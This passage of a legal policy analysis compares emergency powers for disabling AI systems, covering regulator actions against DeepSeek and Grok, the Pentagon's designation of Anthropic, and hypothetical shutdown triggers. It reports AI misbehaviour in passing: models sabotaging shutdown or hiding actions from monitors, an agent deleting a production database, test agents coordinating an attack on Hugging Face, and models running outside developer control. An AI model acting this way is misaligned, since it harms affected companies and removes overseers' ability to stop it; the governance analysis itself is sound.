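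The Garante acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on 30 January 2025. It had asked what personal data the companies behind the app collected, where they stored it and how they used it for training. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority found the answer completely insufficient and ordered an immediate limit on processing Italians' data.

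DeepSeek was harder to control than OpenAI because it denied that the Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, had authority over it. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but people who had installed it could often keep using it. Suspicion of Chinese technology may have added to the urgency. However, the Garante had questioned the company before acting, and refusal to answer a privacy regulator is a normal reason for a privacy order.

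### Grok and laws on online content

Turkey, Indonesia and Malaysia restricted Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, because of what it produced. In July 2025, after an update that made Grok's answers coarser, its replies to Turkish users insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values. Prosecutors in Ankara opened an investigation, and on 9 July a court blocked about 50 specific posts under Turkey's internet law, citing public order. Early reports wrongly described the order as a ban on the whole chatbot.

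Turkish courts had been blocking social media posts under the same law for years before the Grok case, and insulting the president is a crime in Turkey. Public order is a serious ground for blocking insults, but any stretching of the term therefore happened mostly before chatbots existed. The Grok case applied an established practice to machine-written text. The Turkish measure was also narrower than the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks that followed.

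In January 2026 X users were asking Grok to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them undressed or in sexual poses. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed a day later. Indonesia's communications ministry relied on a 2020 regulation that requires online services to keep prohibited content off their systems. Malaysia's regulator used the country's communications law, which bans obscene and offensive content. The regulator had sent X two notices that month and thought the company's response depended too much on users reporting abuse.

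Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X promised or introduced further safeguards. The Indonesian ministry said it could block the service again if the problem returned.

These two blocks were also ordinary uses of content law, since sexual images made without consent are among the main things such rules prohibit. They were broad for that ground, because both governments blocked an entire chatbot over its image tool, much as India blocked all of Telegram over exam channels in June. But regulators have no fixed list of pages to remove when a model can generate new images on request, and they could reasonably say that narrower requests had failed.

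### Chinese chatbots during the university entrance exam

In June 2025, more than 13 million people registered for China's university entrance exam, the gaokao. During exam hours, several leading chatbots stopped analysing photographs of questions. They included Alibaba's Qwen, ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi. Users who tried got a message that the function was unavailable in order to keep the exams fair.

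It is unclear whether the government ordered this. No regulator published an order, and the companies did not announce the change in advance. Several competitors disabled the same feature at the same hours, which suggests an official request or at least an agreement. But each company also had a reason to act alone, because helping to organise cheating in a national exam has been a crime in China since 2015, and no company would want its app used to cheat.

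This is the AI case most like an exam shutdown, because the companies gave the same justification as the governments of Iraq and Syria. The restriction was much less of a burden, since people could still type questions and use the rest of the internet. The case is poor evidence that a legal power is widening, because there is no known order and no known earlier, more serious use of the same power to compare it with. If officials asked for the restriction, it would resemble Jordan's messaging blocks in 2021, which also had no clear legal basis.

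The case also shows that restricting AI during exams does not require a broad emergency law. A few companies control the main chatbots, and they can turn off one feature for a few hours without a shutdown order or help from telecom operators.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The strongest evidence that the grounds have widened comes from a law about government purchasing. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. AIChief's *Senate Democrats push to enshrine Anthropic's AI guardrails* contrasts that position with OpenAI's agreement with the department.

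On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The department formally notified Anthropic in early March. The designation excluded Anthropic from defence work and put pressure on other contractors to stop using its models, but it did not disable Claude, which remained available to the public.

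The department relied on two procurement statutes. One defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary may sabotage a system, insert unwanted functions into it or otherwise subvert it to spy on it or disrupt it. The Secretary must also find that the measure is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Lawmakers had mainly been worried about foreign suppliers, and officials had not publicly used the label against an American company before.

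The government argued that the military can't let a supplier decide which lawful operations its software may support. It also argued, in terms closer to the statute, that a company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if it believed the military had crossed one of the company's limits. Losing a system in combat is a serious danger whoever causes it, and the statute's text does not restrict the word "adversary" to foreign states.

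Anthropic replied that it had openly negotiated contract terms, which is very different from sabotage, and that the government was punishing it for its public views on AI safety. It also said it could not reach or switch off a model running on the military's classified networks. The department could have bought another company's model if it disliked the terms.

Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make Anthropic provide its technology without the restrictions. This threat gives some reason to suspect that the stated ground was a pretext for winning the contract dispute, since it is hard to see why the military would compel a supplier to provide software it sincerely considered a sabotage risk. However, the military may have valued the software and considered only the company's control over it dangerous.

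The courts' first rulings applied only while the litigation continued, and they differed between the two statutes. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against the measures before her. She found that they were probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech, and that the statute did not support treating an American company as a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other statute. It gave more weight to the military's control over its technology during a conflict than to Anthropic's financial losses, but agreed to hear the case quickly.

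In its refusal, the appeals court did not rule that the designation was lawful. Judge Lin's ruling was also preliminary, but it dealt more directly with whether officials had stretched the law. Senator Schiff, who later introduced the MONITOR Act, called the action "hostile" and "dictatorial" in an interview reproduced by AIChief.

On balance, this looks like a widening of grounds, because officials used a power meant for hidden sabotage against a supplier that had stated its conditions openly. They could have ended the contract instead. The government's fear that Anthropic might switch off its own model makes the case less clear-cut. That fear is also a problem for anyone who wants developers to maintain a kill switch, since the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the same ability that the Pentagon described as a danger.

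The FRONTIER Act's clause against parallel powers would probably not have prevented the designation. It covers only actions officials take because a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Pentagon's stated ground was a supplier's reliability.

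## Emergency powers elsewhere that stayed narrow, widened or were bypassed

Laws for disabling AI systems are too new to show how their wording will work over decades, but some other emergency powers have long records. US stock exchanges have had a numerical rule for halting trading since 1988, and halts have stayed rare. American presidents have declared a growing number of emergencies under two statutes from the 1970s. The UK has had a strict emergency law since 2004, but ministers avoided using it during the Covid-19 pandemic.

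These three cases were chosen because their outcomes differ, so they can't show how often a given kind of wording works. They also differ in several other ways, so any explanation of the outcomes is tentative.

### Stock exchange circuit breakers

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%. The exchanges responded with circuit breakers, rules that halt all share trading when an index falls by a set amount in a day. Their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approved the rules in 1988. Under the current rule, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, a broader index, falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, but only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day.

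The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives the history of the rule up to March 2021:

| In force from | Thresholds | Size of fall when set | Days on which trading halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 Dow points | 12% and 19% | None |
| 1997 | 350 and 550 Dow points | 5.4% and 8.5% | 27 October 1997 |
| 1998 | Percentage of the Dow | 10%, 20% and 30% | None |
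| 2012 | Percentage of the S&P 500 | 7%, 13% and 20% | 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020 |

Because the exchanges first set the thresholds in points, the trigger became easier to reach as share prices rose. By January 1997, the original 250 points would have been a fall of less than 4%. The exchanges raised the first threshold to 350 points, but on 27 October 1997 the Dow reached it at 2:36 p.m. with a fall of only 4.54%. Trading resumed half an hour later, prices kept falling, and the market closed for the day at 3:30 when the Dow reached the second threshold. SEC staff later noted that the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and found little evidence of the kind of market breakdown that would justify a halt.

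The exchanges wrote their rule after a 22.6% crash, but it stopped trading over a much smaller fall, even though nobody had tried to broaden it. A numerical trigger can widen by itself if its unit changes in value. The error was easy to see, and the exchanges switched to percentages within six months. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New 'Circuit Breakers' for Stock Trading* reports a concern that the old thresholds stopped trading too quickly and might cause panic selling. By contrast, India's parliamentary committee asked for a definition of "public emergency" in 2021, and the rules still lack one.

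The new percentages turned out to be too high. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow dropped about 9% and rebounded within minutes. It never reached the 10% threshold, and the rule didn't allow a halt at that level after 2:30 p.m. anyway. The exchanges lowered the thresholds in 2012.

All four halts in March 2020, during the market's reaction to Covid-19, came at the 7% threshold. On 16 March the S&P 500 reached it one second after the market opened. That was the only one of the four days on which the index fell more than 10%. A 10% threshold would therefore probably have produced one halt instead of four, though the halts themselves may have affected how far prices fell.

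The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its members came from the exchanges and their industry regulator, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, so the group was partly judging its own rule. It showed that prices became steadier after trading resumed, but they might have settled without a halt. In 2022 the SEC approved the thresholds as a permanent rule.

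The circuit breakers may have stayed narrow because the trigger is a public number, because they operate automatically, or because nobody gains much from misusing them. The public number helped people notice the mistake in 1997 but didn't prevent it. Automatic operation better explains why nobody has stretched the rule in a particular case. A computer system checks the index every second and sends a message when the index crosses a threshold, so no official can decide to halt trading after a fall of only 5%. But the system also can't respond to a danger that doesn't push the index past a threshold, as in 2010.

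Trading halts are automatic, but the rule that triggers them can still be rewritten, and incentives probably matter more in keeping it narrow. Exchanges earn money when people trade, so a needless halt costs them revenue, and a 15-minute pause in share trading is of little use to a government that wants to silence critics. The exchanges raised the thresholds after a halt that seemed unnecessary and lowered them after a crash that hadn't triggered one. An agency that wanted more halts could have kept lowering the thresholds.

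### The National Emergencies Act and IEEPA

In 1973 a US Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in effect, including a banking emergency that President Franklin Roosevelt had declared 40 years earlier. Little writes on History.com that Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four. The Act requires presidents to announce an emergency publicly, and it lapses after a year unless the president renews it. But the Act doesn't define an emergency, so legally the president only has to declare one.

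A declaration gives the president access to powers in other laws. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counts 137 such powers, including powers to shut down or take over communications facilities. Presidents have most often used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets them freeze foreign property and block transactions. IEEPA also requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes mainly from abroad.

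The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026, the great majority of them under IEEPA. From 1981 to early 2025, presidents declared about seven per four-year term, according to an analysis in The Spokesman-Review (2025). President Trump declared nine in the first eight months of his second term.

Many US national emergencies have lasted for decades. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number in force in early 2026 at 48. The oldest dates from November 1979, during the Iranian hostage crisis, and Trump renewed it in November 2025. Another emergency over Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, but presidents have kept renewing it. The emergency after Hurricane Katrina, by contrast, lasted eight weeks.

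A long emergency doesn't by itself show that the grounds have widened, since a foreign government can remain hostile for decades. But Goitein writes that presidents have treated IEEPA as a general sanctions power from the start, and that Congress has largely accepted this. In practice, presidents have declared an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to conduct ordinary foreign policy.

Presidents used emergency powers outside IEEPA sparingly for more than 40 years. Goitein counts five such declarations before 2019, all in response to sudden events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall after Congress had refused the money, and said, "I didn't need to do this." In 2022 President Biden tried to use an emergency power to cancel student debt, but the Supreme Court blocked him. The National Emergencies Act had left presidents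 free to use emergency powers in this way since 1976, and their own restraint, more than the Act's text, had kept its use narrow.

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump declared an energy emergency, citing insufficient production. Agencies then used the declaration to keep coal plants open and reduce environmental reviews, while the administration obstructed new wind power (Diamond, 2026). Diamond, who works for an environmental law organisation, concludes in *One Emergency After Another* that the shortage was a pretext for promoting fossil fuels. Obstructing wind power during a declared shortage is good evidence for this, though officials may sincerely have thought that only plants that run in any weather would solve the shortage.

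#### Why Congress rarely ends an emergency

The 1976 Act originally let both houses of Congress end an emergency by a resolution that didn't need the president's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional. Congress now has to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Both houses voted to end the border emergency in 2019, but Trump vetoed the resolution. Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023 with Biden's signature. Congress can therefore usually end an emergency only if the president agrees.

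Diamond adds that courts often refuse to review whether an emergency exists because they consider it a political question. Nearly 100 of the emergency provisions have no meaningful condition beyond a declaration of emergency, so a judge who won't review the declaration has little else to examine.

#### The tariff ruling of 2026

In 2025 Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. He declared emergencies over drug trafficking and over trade deficits, which his order called "large and persistent". A persistent deficit is hard to describe as unusual, though the government argued that years of deficits had hollowed out American manufacturing.

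In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs. They reasoned that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them, and that Congress had used explicit words when it granted tariff powers in other laws. The Court thus enforced the limits on what a president may do in an emergency without deciding whether the emergencies Trump had declared were real. A month later, Trump renewed the trade-deficit emergency.

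The result suggests that judges find it easier to enforce a list of permitted measures than a condition such as "extraordinary threat". They can compare a tariff with the text of a statute without second-guessing a president about foreign dangers. An article on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, suggests another reason the government lost. Foreign targets of sanctions often have few legal arguments in American courts, whereas American companies can afford major lawsuits and bring the full range of constitutional claims. If that is right, IEEPA's grounds widened for decades partly because the people it affected were badly placed to object.

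The ruling invalidated tariffs that had raised more than $130 billion. Within hours, the administration imposed replacements under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Section 122 served as a parallel power, but with stricter limits. It limits tariffs to 150 days and a maximum rate of 15%, whereas the rate on most Chinese goods under IEEPA had at one point reached 145%.

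### The UK Civil Contingencies Act

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets British ministers make emergency regulations that can do almost anything an act of parliament can. They can use this power only when an event or situation threatens "serious damage" to human welfare or the environment, or when war or terrorism threatens serious damage to security. The emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen. The regulations must also be urgently needed, and existing law must be inadequate or too slow or uncertain to rely on. Parliament has to approve the regulations within days, and they expire after about a month unless ministers make them again.

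The government appears never to have made emergency regulations under the 2004 Act. It chose not to even for Covid-19, which threatened serious damage to human welfare. Instead it imposed lockdowns in England under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, and rushed the Coronavirus Act 2020 through Parliament to change how public services operated. Moosavian, a law lecturer at the University of Leeds, considers the 2004 Act the emergency law best suited to the purpose, and says it was the least used "for reasons which should not be tolerated".

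One reason is that the 2004 Act's emergency powers are available when existing powers are insufficient, according to a government review of the Act (UK Government, 2022). If the 1984 Act already allowed lockdowns, ministers would have had difficulty showing that they needed the 2004 Act for the same purpose. A last-resort condition like this keeps a dangerous power in reserve, but it also leads officials to use whatever weaker law they can find.

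That doesn't explain the Coronavirus Act, which ministers wanted because existing powers were not enough. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that ministers could get new powers quickly in only two ways, through a fast-track bill or through regulations under the 2004 Act. Time limits probably influenced their choice. The bill, as first drafted, gave them powers for two years, while Sinclair notes that regulations under the 2004 Act would have needed renewal every few weeks. Professor King told another UK Parliament inquiry that monthly renewal would have been "untenable" for some of the new powers. The Institute for Government's *Government emergency powers and coronavirus* points out that some changes to public services might have to last for some time.

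Critics suspected that ministers wanted to avoid scrutiny. In *We have special legislation to cope with crises like Covid*, Lent (2020) asked whether the 2004 Act's emphasis on scrutiny had put them off using it. A UK parliamentary committee later found that most of the new laws, including the most far-reaching, had taken effect as ministerial regulations, often without Parliament's prior approval. The committee accepted that urgency sometimes, but not always, justified this.

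The suspicion that ministers chose other laws to avoid scrutiny is more persuasive for the lockdowns than for the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament itself passed, though hastily. Regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 can also take effect before Parliament votes, so using that Act would not have guaranteed prior approval. It would mainly have forced ministers to return to Parliament sooner and more often. An independent commission, in a report published by the Bingham Centre, rejected the idea that the 2004 Act was generally suitable for public health emergencies. Ministers may therefore have had good practical reasons for choosing other laws, even if they also welcomed the reduced scrutiny.

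### When officials choose an easier power

The Civil Contingencies Act has never been abused, but that proves little about its wording if ministers never use it. Officials may leave a power with a strict trigger unused because another law lets them do the same thing more easily. Researchers who want to know whether a limit has worked also need to look at the laws officials used instead.

The effect of bypassing a law this way depends on the limits in the other law. Section 144 gave Indian officials an easier test for shutdowns, and the 1984 Act let British ministers avoid the monthly renewals. Section 122 let Trump keep some tariffs, but only at a capped rate and for a fixed time, so the Supreme Court's ruling still constrained him.

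Each condition added to an emergency law therefore makes that law harder to misuse, but also gives officials a reason to look for another law. Requiring monthly renewal is reasonable after a flood, when the worst may be over in weeks. In a pandemic that lasts two years, the same requirement may lead ministers to avoid the law altogether, in which case its other safeguards would not apply either.

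Legislators can try to stop governments from using other laws in place of the emergency law, as the FRONTIER Act's clause on other federal powers would do for catastrophic AI risks. The British case shows that this is difficult, because ministers need the 1984 Act for ordinary outbreaks of disease, and barring them from using it in a severe one would take away a public health power when they needed it most. A more workable rule might let them use the ordinary law but apply the emergency law's time limits and votes to any measure that covers the whole country.

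## Testing possible legal triggers for disabling AI systems

A strict trigger can push officials towards an easier law, as British ministers showed during Covid-19. A legislature that wants a disabling power for AI therefore needs to know which requests a trigger would let through, and what officials could do after a refusal. Four simplified designs make the choices easier to compare:

- Design A lets a minister stop an AI system whenever public safety requires it.
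- Design B lists two harms and sets a floor for each. The minister can act only if the system has caused, or is likely to cause, at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage in one incident.
- Design C requires a certificate from an independent technical body. The body must find that a named system is carrying out or materially helping a serious attack, or that it is running outside its developer's control.
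- Design D keeps C's certificate and adds five limits. Officials can't use the power for forbidden purposes, which include exams, protests and elections. A judge must rule on the order within five days, and it expires after 30. It has no legal force unless the government publishes it. Officials can't use any other law to stop the same system.

### Where published proposals fit

Design B takes its figures from the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill's sponsors describe a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but the Secretary of Homeland Security can use it only after determining that a "covered incident" has already occurred. One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

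The other kinds of covered incident have no numeric threshold. They include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The last kind is very broad. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu 2026) describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April, and even that might qualify. The bill requires a proportionate response, which would probably rule out shutting down a whole model over one database. But the ten-death threshold won't restrain officials if they can get the same power through a kind of incident that has no threshold.

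The department would also redefine each year which companies and models the bill covers, and the bill has no equivalent of the FRONTIER Act's ban on lowering the threshold. A shutdown order would have no expiry date. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and the request would count as refused if the Secretary did not respond within five days.

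A British proposal falls between designs A and B. The Labour MP Alex Sobel's amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, published by the UK Parliament as *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, would let a minister shut down AI systems or entire data centres if there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that a security compromise involving AI poses a catastrophic risk. The definition of that risk covers large-scale disruption to essential services and severe harm to human life, but sets no numerical thresholds. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

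The published proposal closest to C and D comes from Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes an independent agency that could review a credible, acute threat within 72 hours and then issue a temporary order. The agency would need independent validation and a written determination within 30 days. If it missed a deadline, the order would lapse, and courts would review the result. The proposal does not list forbidden purposes or stop officials from using other laws.

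### Four requests

A trigger can fail in two ways. A wrongful approval stops a system without a good enough reason, while a wrongful refusal leaves a dangerous one running. Two of the four invented requests deserve a refusal and two deserve approval:

| Request | Better answer | A: public safety | B: deaths or damage | C: certified finding | D: C with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots off on exam mornings | Refuse | Wrongful approval | Refused, unless officials inflate the damage | Refused | Refused |
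| Image generator off during a riot | Refuse, on balance | Wrongful approval | Wrongful approval if a forecast is enough; refused if officials need proof | Refused | Refused |
| Model stopped while aiding an attack on hospitals | Approve | Approved | Approved if a forecast is enough; wrongful refusal if officials need proof | Approved, perhaps too late | Approved, perhaps too late |
| Model running outside its developer's control | Approve | Approved | Wrongful refusal, unless officials guess at future deaths | Approved | Approved, but needs renewal |

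#### Exam mornings

An education ministry might ask for every chatbot to go offline from 8:00 to noon on ten exam days. Everyone else who uses a chatbot would lose access during those hours, even though the ministry could collect phones at the exam room door instead.

The request passes under Design A because officials can argue, as Rajasthan's did, that cheating might lead to disorder and so threaten public safety. It could also pass under Design B, even though cheating kills nobody, because officials could count the cost of repeating a cancelled exam. If two million candidates each lost $50 in travel, lodging and wages, the total would be $100 million. The request therefore fails under Design B only if somebody checks the estimate.

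Designs C and D do not permit disabling chatbots to prevent exam cheating, because a chatbot that answers a question is neither attacking anyone nor out of control. This holds only if the statute lists the specific findings that justify disabling a system. If it required only "a technical finding of risk", the independent body could meet that requirement by truthfully certifying that chatbots can solve the exam.

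#### The riot

Suppose three people have died in a riot and fake photographs of a burned shrine are spreading, some of them made with a popular image generator. The police want the generator disabled nationwide for 48 hours. Disabling it would not remove the pictures already in circulation, and people could use another generator or old photographs. Refusing the request is probably right, but this is a closer call than the exam case, because a convincing fake can get someone killed within hours.

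Design A allows the request. Under design B, the result depends on how the statute treats forecasts. The police can predict seven more deaths, and nobody can prove them wrong. Designs C and D rule out the request because the generator is not helping with an attack in the sense the statute requires. If people were using the generator to produce a steady stream of fakes that sent crowds to particular addresses, refusing the request could be wrongful under both C and D.

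#### The attack on hospitals

Suppose criminals are using a developer's hosted model to break into hospital networks and to rewrite their attack code as defenders respond. The developer closes their accounts, but they keep opening new ones. Four hospitals are turning ambulances away. Temporarily disabling the model is justified, even though doctors have not yet confirmed any deaths.

Design B handles this badly because doctors may need weeks to establish whether a delayed ambulance caused a death, and accountants may need longer to estimate the damage. A legislature could speed up B by letting officials rely on forecasts, but that would also allow the riot request.

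Designs C and D depend on how fast someone can trace the attack to a particular model. In a real incident in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents under test found a way to communicate, and 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026). An independent body could not have identified which system to disable during those four days. In a hospital attack, the developer might be able to identify the model sooner from its logs, but it would have to check them and share what it found.

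#### Outside the developer's control

If a copy of a model is running on rented servers and its developer can't stop it, officials should act even if it hasn't harmed anyone, because they may lose the chance if it spreads. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls shutdown relatively straightforward while a system is confined to data centres, but much harder once it has spread to personal computers.

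Design B fails most clearly here because nobody has died and any estimate of future deaths would be a guess. Designs C and D allow the request because loss of control is one of their two findings. But the order has to bind whoever runs the servers, since the developer has already lost control of the copy. The British amendment therefore suits this case better than a law that reaches only developers.

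The scores for C and D are somewhat too high, because their two findings fit these four requests and a real legislature won't know the requests in advance. A broad standard such as A is better at dealing with dangers that nobody thought to list. For example, if a model persuaded large numbers of vulnerable users to harm themselves, it might be neither aiding an attack nor outside its developer's control. Disabling it would then be allowed under A but not under C or D.

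### What design D adds

Design C works if the certifying body is competent and honest, and most of D's extra limits matter when it isn't. For example, an education ministry might persuade the body that chatbots are "outside their developers' control" because students use them in breach of the terms of service. Under D, a judge could compare the dates of the order with the exam timetable and conclude that the order had a forbidden purpose.

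The judge would have to look beyond the ground stated in the order. West Bengal's 2022 order did not mention exams, so a rule against orders that name exams would not have applied to it. The statute could instead presume a forbidden purpose when an order coincides with an exam, election or announced protest, and require the government to prove otherwise.

A ruling within five days would also come too late for a stop that lasts four hours. But a ministry knows its exam timetable months ahead and has no reason to act before a judge can hear the case. The law could require prior approval for any planned stop and allow review after the fact only for sudden dangers. American safety law has both kinds of procedure. When a workplace inspector finds an imminent danger, Perez explains, the Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court to order a halt. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator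 can issue its own order for up to 60 days if going to court first is impracticable.

If an order is valid only when published, the developer has a reason to enforce the publication rule. Indian officials had a duty to publish shutdown orders, but an operator that received an unpublished order still had to consider the risk to its licence of refusing. Under D, the developer could lawfully ignore an unpublished order. During an attack, the government would need to withhold technical details that might help the attackers, so the published version would sometimes be short.

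If orders to disable AI systems expire automatically, the law also needs a rule against issuing the same order again. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster in 2010, the US Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A judge blocked the halt with an injunction, so the department withdrew the order and issued another to the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that ruling because the injunction covered only the first order. Officials could avoid a limit on orders to disable AI systems in the same way unless it also covered later orders based on the same facts.

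D's ban on using other laws is its strongest limit, but it also causes the most trouble. Officials who are refused under A, B or C can look for a similar power in another law. Under D the refusal is final, which is useful when officials want a shutdown for exams but dangerous if the certifier is wrong about a real attack. Read literally, D would also have ruled out the Italian order against ChatGPT and the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks on Grok. The FRONTIER Act's narrower ban avoids this problem, but officials can get around it by citing a different ground. A compromise would allow the use of other laws but apply D's requirements for a judge, an expiry date and publication to every order that stops a whole system.

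### Ackerman's rising majorities

A copy of a model running outside its developer's control is no safer once a 30-day order expires, so officials would have to renew the order under design D. If the same minister can renew it indefinitely, the expiry date only adds paperwork. An article published by Temple University calls this an "exit problem", in which emergency laws set out who can declare an emergency and how, but not clearly enough how it ends.

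The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a solution in *The Emergency Constitution*, a response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the laws that followed. Ackerman (2004) would let the president use emergency powers alone for only about a week, long enough for Congress to meet and vote. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two months. A second two-month extension would require 60% of the votes, a third 70%, and any later one 80%.

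Under Ackerman's plan, if all 435 members of the House of Representatives voted, the number needed to extend an emergency would rise from 218 to 261, 305 and finally 348. After about six months, 88 members could end the emergency by voting against extending it. Under the National Emergencies Act, opponents usually need two-thirds of both houses. The emergency would also end under Ackerman's plan if Congress did nothing, whereas it continues under the present law.

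The reasoning is that almost everyone supports emergency measures straight after an attack, when the government needs to act quickly. As the months pass, a government that still faces a real emergency should be able to persuade some of its opponents, but one using the power for party advantage will find this much harder.

Ackerman's plan would have little effect on exam shutdowns, because they end long before the first vote. A legislature could adapt it by counting repeated uses instead of months. The first use on a given ground might need a simple majority to confirm it afterwards, the second 60%, and so on. Iraq's annual exam shutdowns would have needed 80% in the fourth year. But officials could claim a different ground for each new use, so someone would still have to decide which uses were alike.

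The rising majorities could also end an order that is still needed. If a model remains dangerous for two years, 88 House members could allow it back into use because of its economic value or to win a concession on an unrelated bill. Congress could avoid this by passing an ordinary law against that model. Such a law needs only a simple majority in the House, though it often needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Ackerman's rule would then force Congress to replace the temporary order with ordinary legislation or let it end.

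Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, object to the idea that grave danger calls for leaving the ordinary constitution behind. Their objection has less force against an order that stops one AI model under ordinary court review. But it is a good reason to keep the law allowing such orders separate from a general state of emergency, which would also give the government many other powers.

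### An arithmetic illustration

Suppose officials make 40 routine requests a year to stop AI systems, for exams, local crime and similar matters, and that none deserves approval. Suppose also that one real emergency occurs every ten years, and that officials always get permission to stop the system. All these figures are invented:

| Routine requests wrongly granted | Wrongful uses a year | Rightful uses a year | Ratio |
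|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 0.1 | 20 to 1 |
| 0.5% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 to 1 |

A system that refuses 95% of bad requests would still produce 20 wrongful uses for every rightful one, because bad requests are so much more common than emergencies. If it refused 99.5% of them, wrongful uses would still outnumber rightful ones two to one. It would have to refuse 99.75% for the two to be equal.

The ratio does not show whether the power is worth having, since one rightful use could prevent a disaster while a wrongful one might make people lose a morning's work. At 5%, the power does more good than harm if one rightful use prevents more harm than 20 wrongful ones cause. A rightful use that stops an attack on hospitals may well prevent that much harm.

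A stricter trigger may also miss real emergencies. Suppose it cuts the error rate from 5% to 0.5% but prevents officials from acting in half of all real emergencies. Over ten years, it would prevent an average of 18 wrongful uses and half a rightful one. The change would be worthwhile only if stopping one real emergency matters less than preventing 36 wrongful uses. Someone who expects AI emergencies to be catastrophic would therefore reject the stricter trigger, unlike someone who expects them to resemble India's exam shutdowns.

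The number of requests would probably not stay at 40. If an education ministry gets an AI system stopped for one exam, it will ask again for the next, and other ministries may follow. Forbidding a purpose could reduce both the number of requests and the share that succeed, because officials seldom spend time on applications they are sure to lose. The illustration also treats errors as independent, but one wrongly granted exam request may become the precedent for the next ten.

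### One model or a whole service

Unlike an internet shutdown, an order to disable AI can cover one model, one feature or a few accounts. The AI Kill Switch Act lists such options, including suspending particular users and moving customers to an earlier version of a model. A narrower order does less harm, but this may make it easier to widen the grounds for issuing one. If exam-day restrictions affect only photographs of questions, as they did in Chinese chatbots in 2025, few people will think them worth a lawsuit.

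The number of systems that officials want to stop can also suggest their purpose. Stopping one chatbot during an exam does little because students can open another, so an education ministry has to ask for all of them to be stopped. An order against a model that has escaped its developer's control needs to name only that model. A statute could therefore require a separate order and certificate for each system, which would hardly slow a response to a single dangerous model but would make a general exam ban laborious. If many models shared a flaw, however, officials would need several certificates quickly.

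A legally narrow order can have a much broader effect. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models. The company could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. A judge reviewing an order to restrict an AI system would therefore have to ask whom the order names and whether the developer can separate those users from others.

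### The case against a statute

Officials can game a numeric trigger by choosing what to count, such as the cost of an exam resit. Precise definitions help, but they also create loopholes. The AI Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately trying to find a system's flaws). Tom's Hardware points out that an event identical to the OpenAI agents' escape would therefore not appear to trigger the emergency power. The agents were being tested, but the company they attacked was not part of the test. Ending the exclusion once a system affects outsiders would close this loophole.

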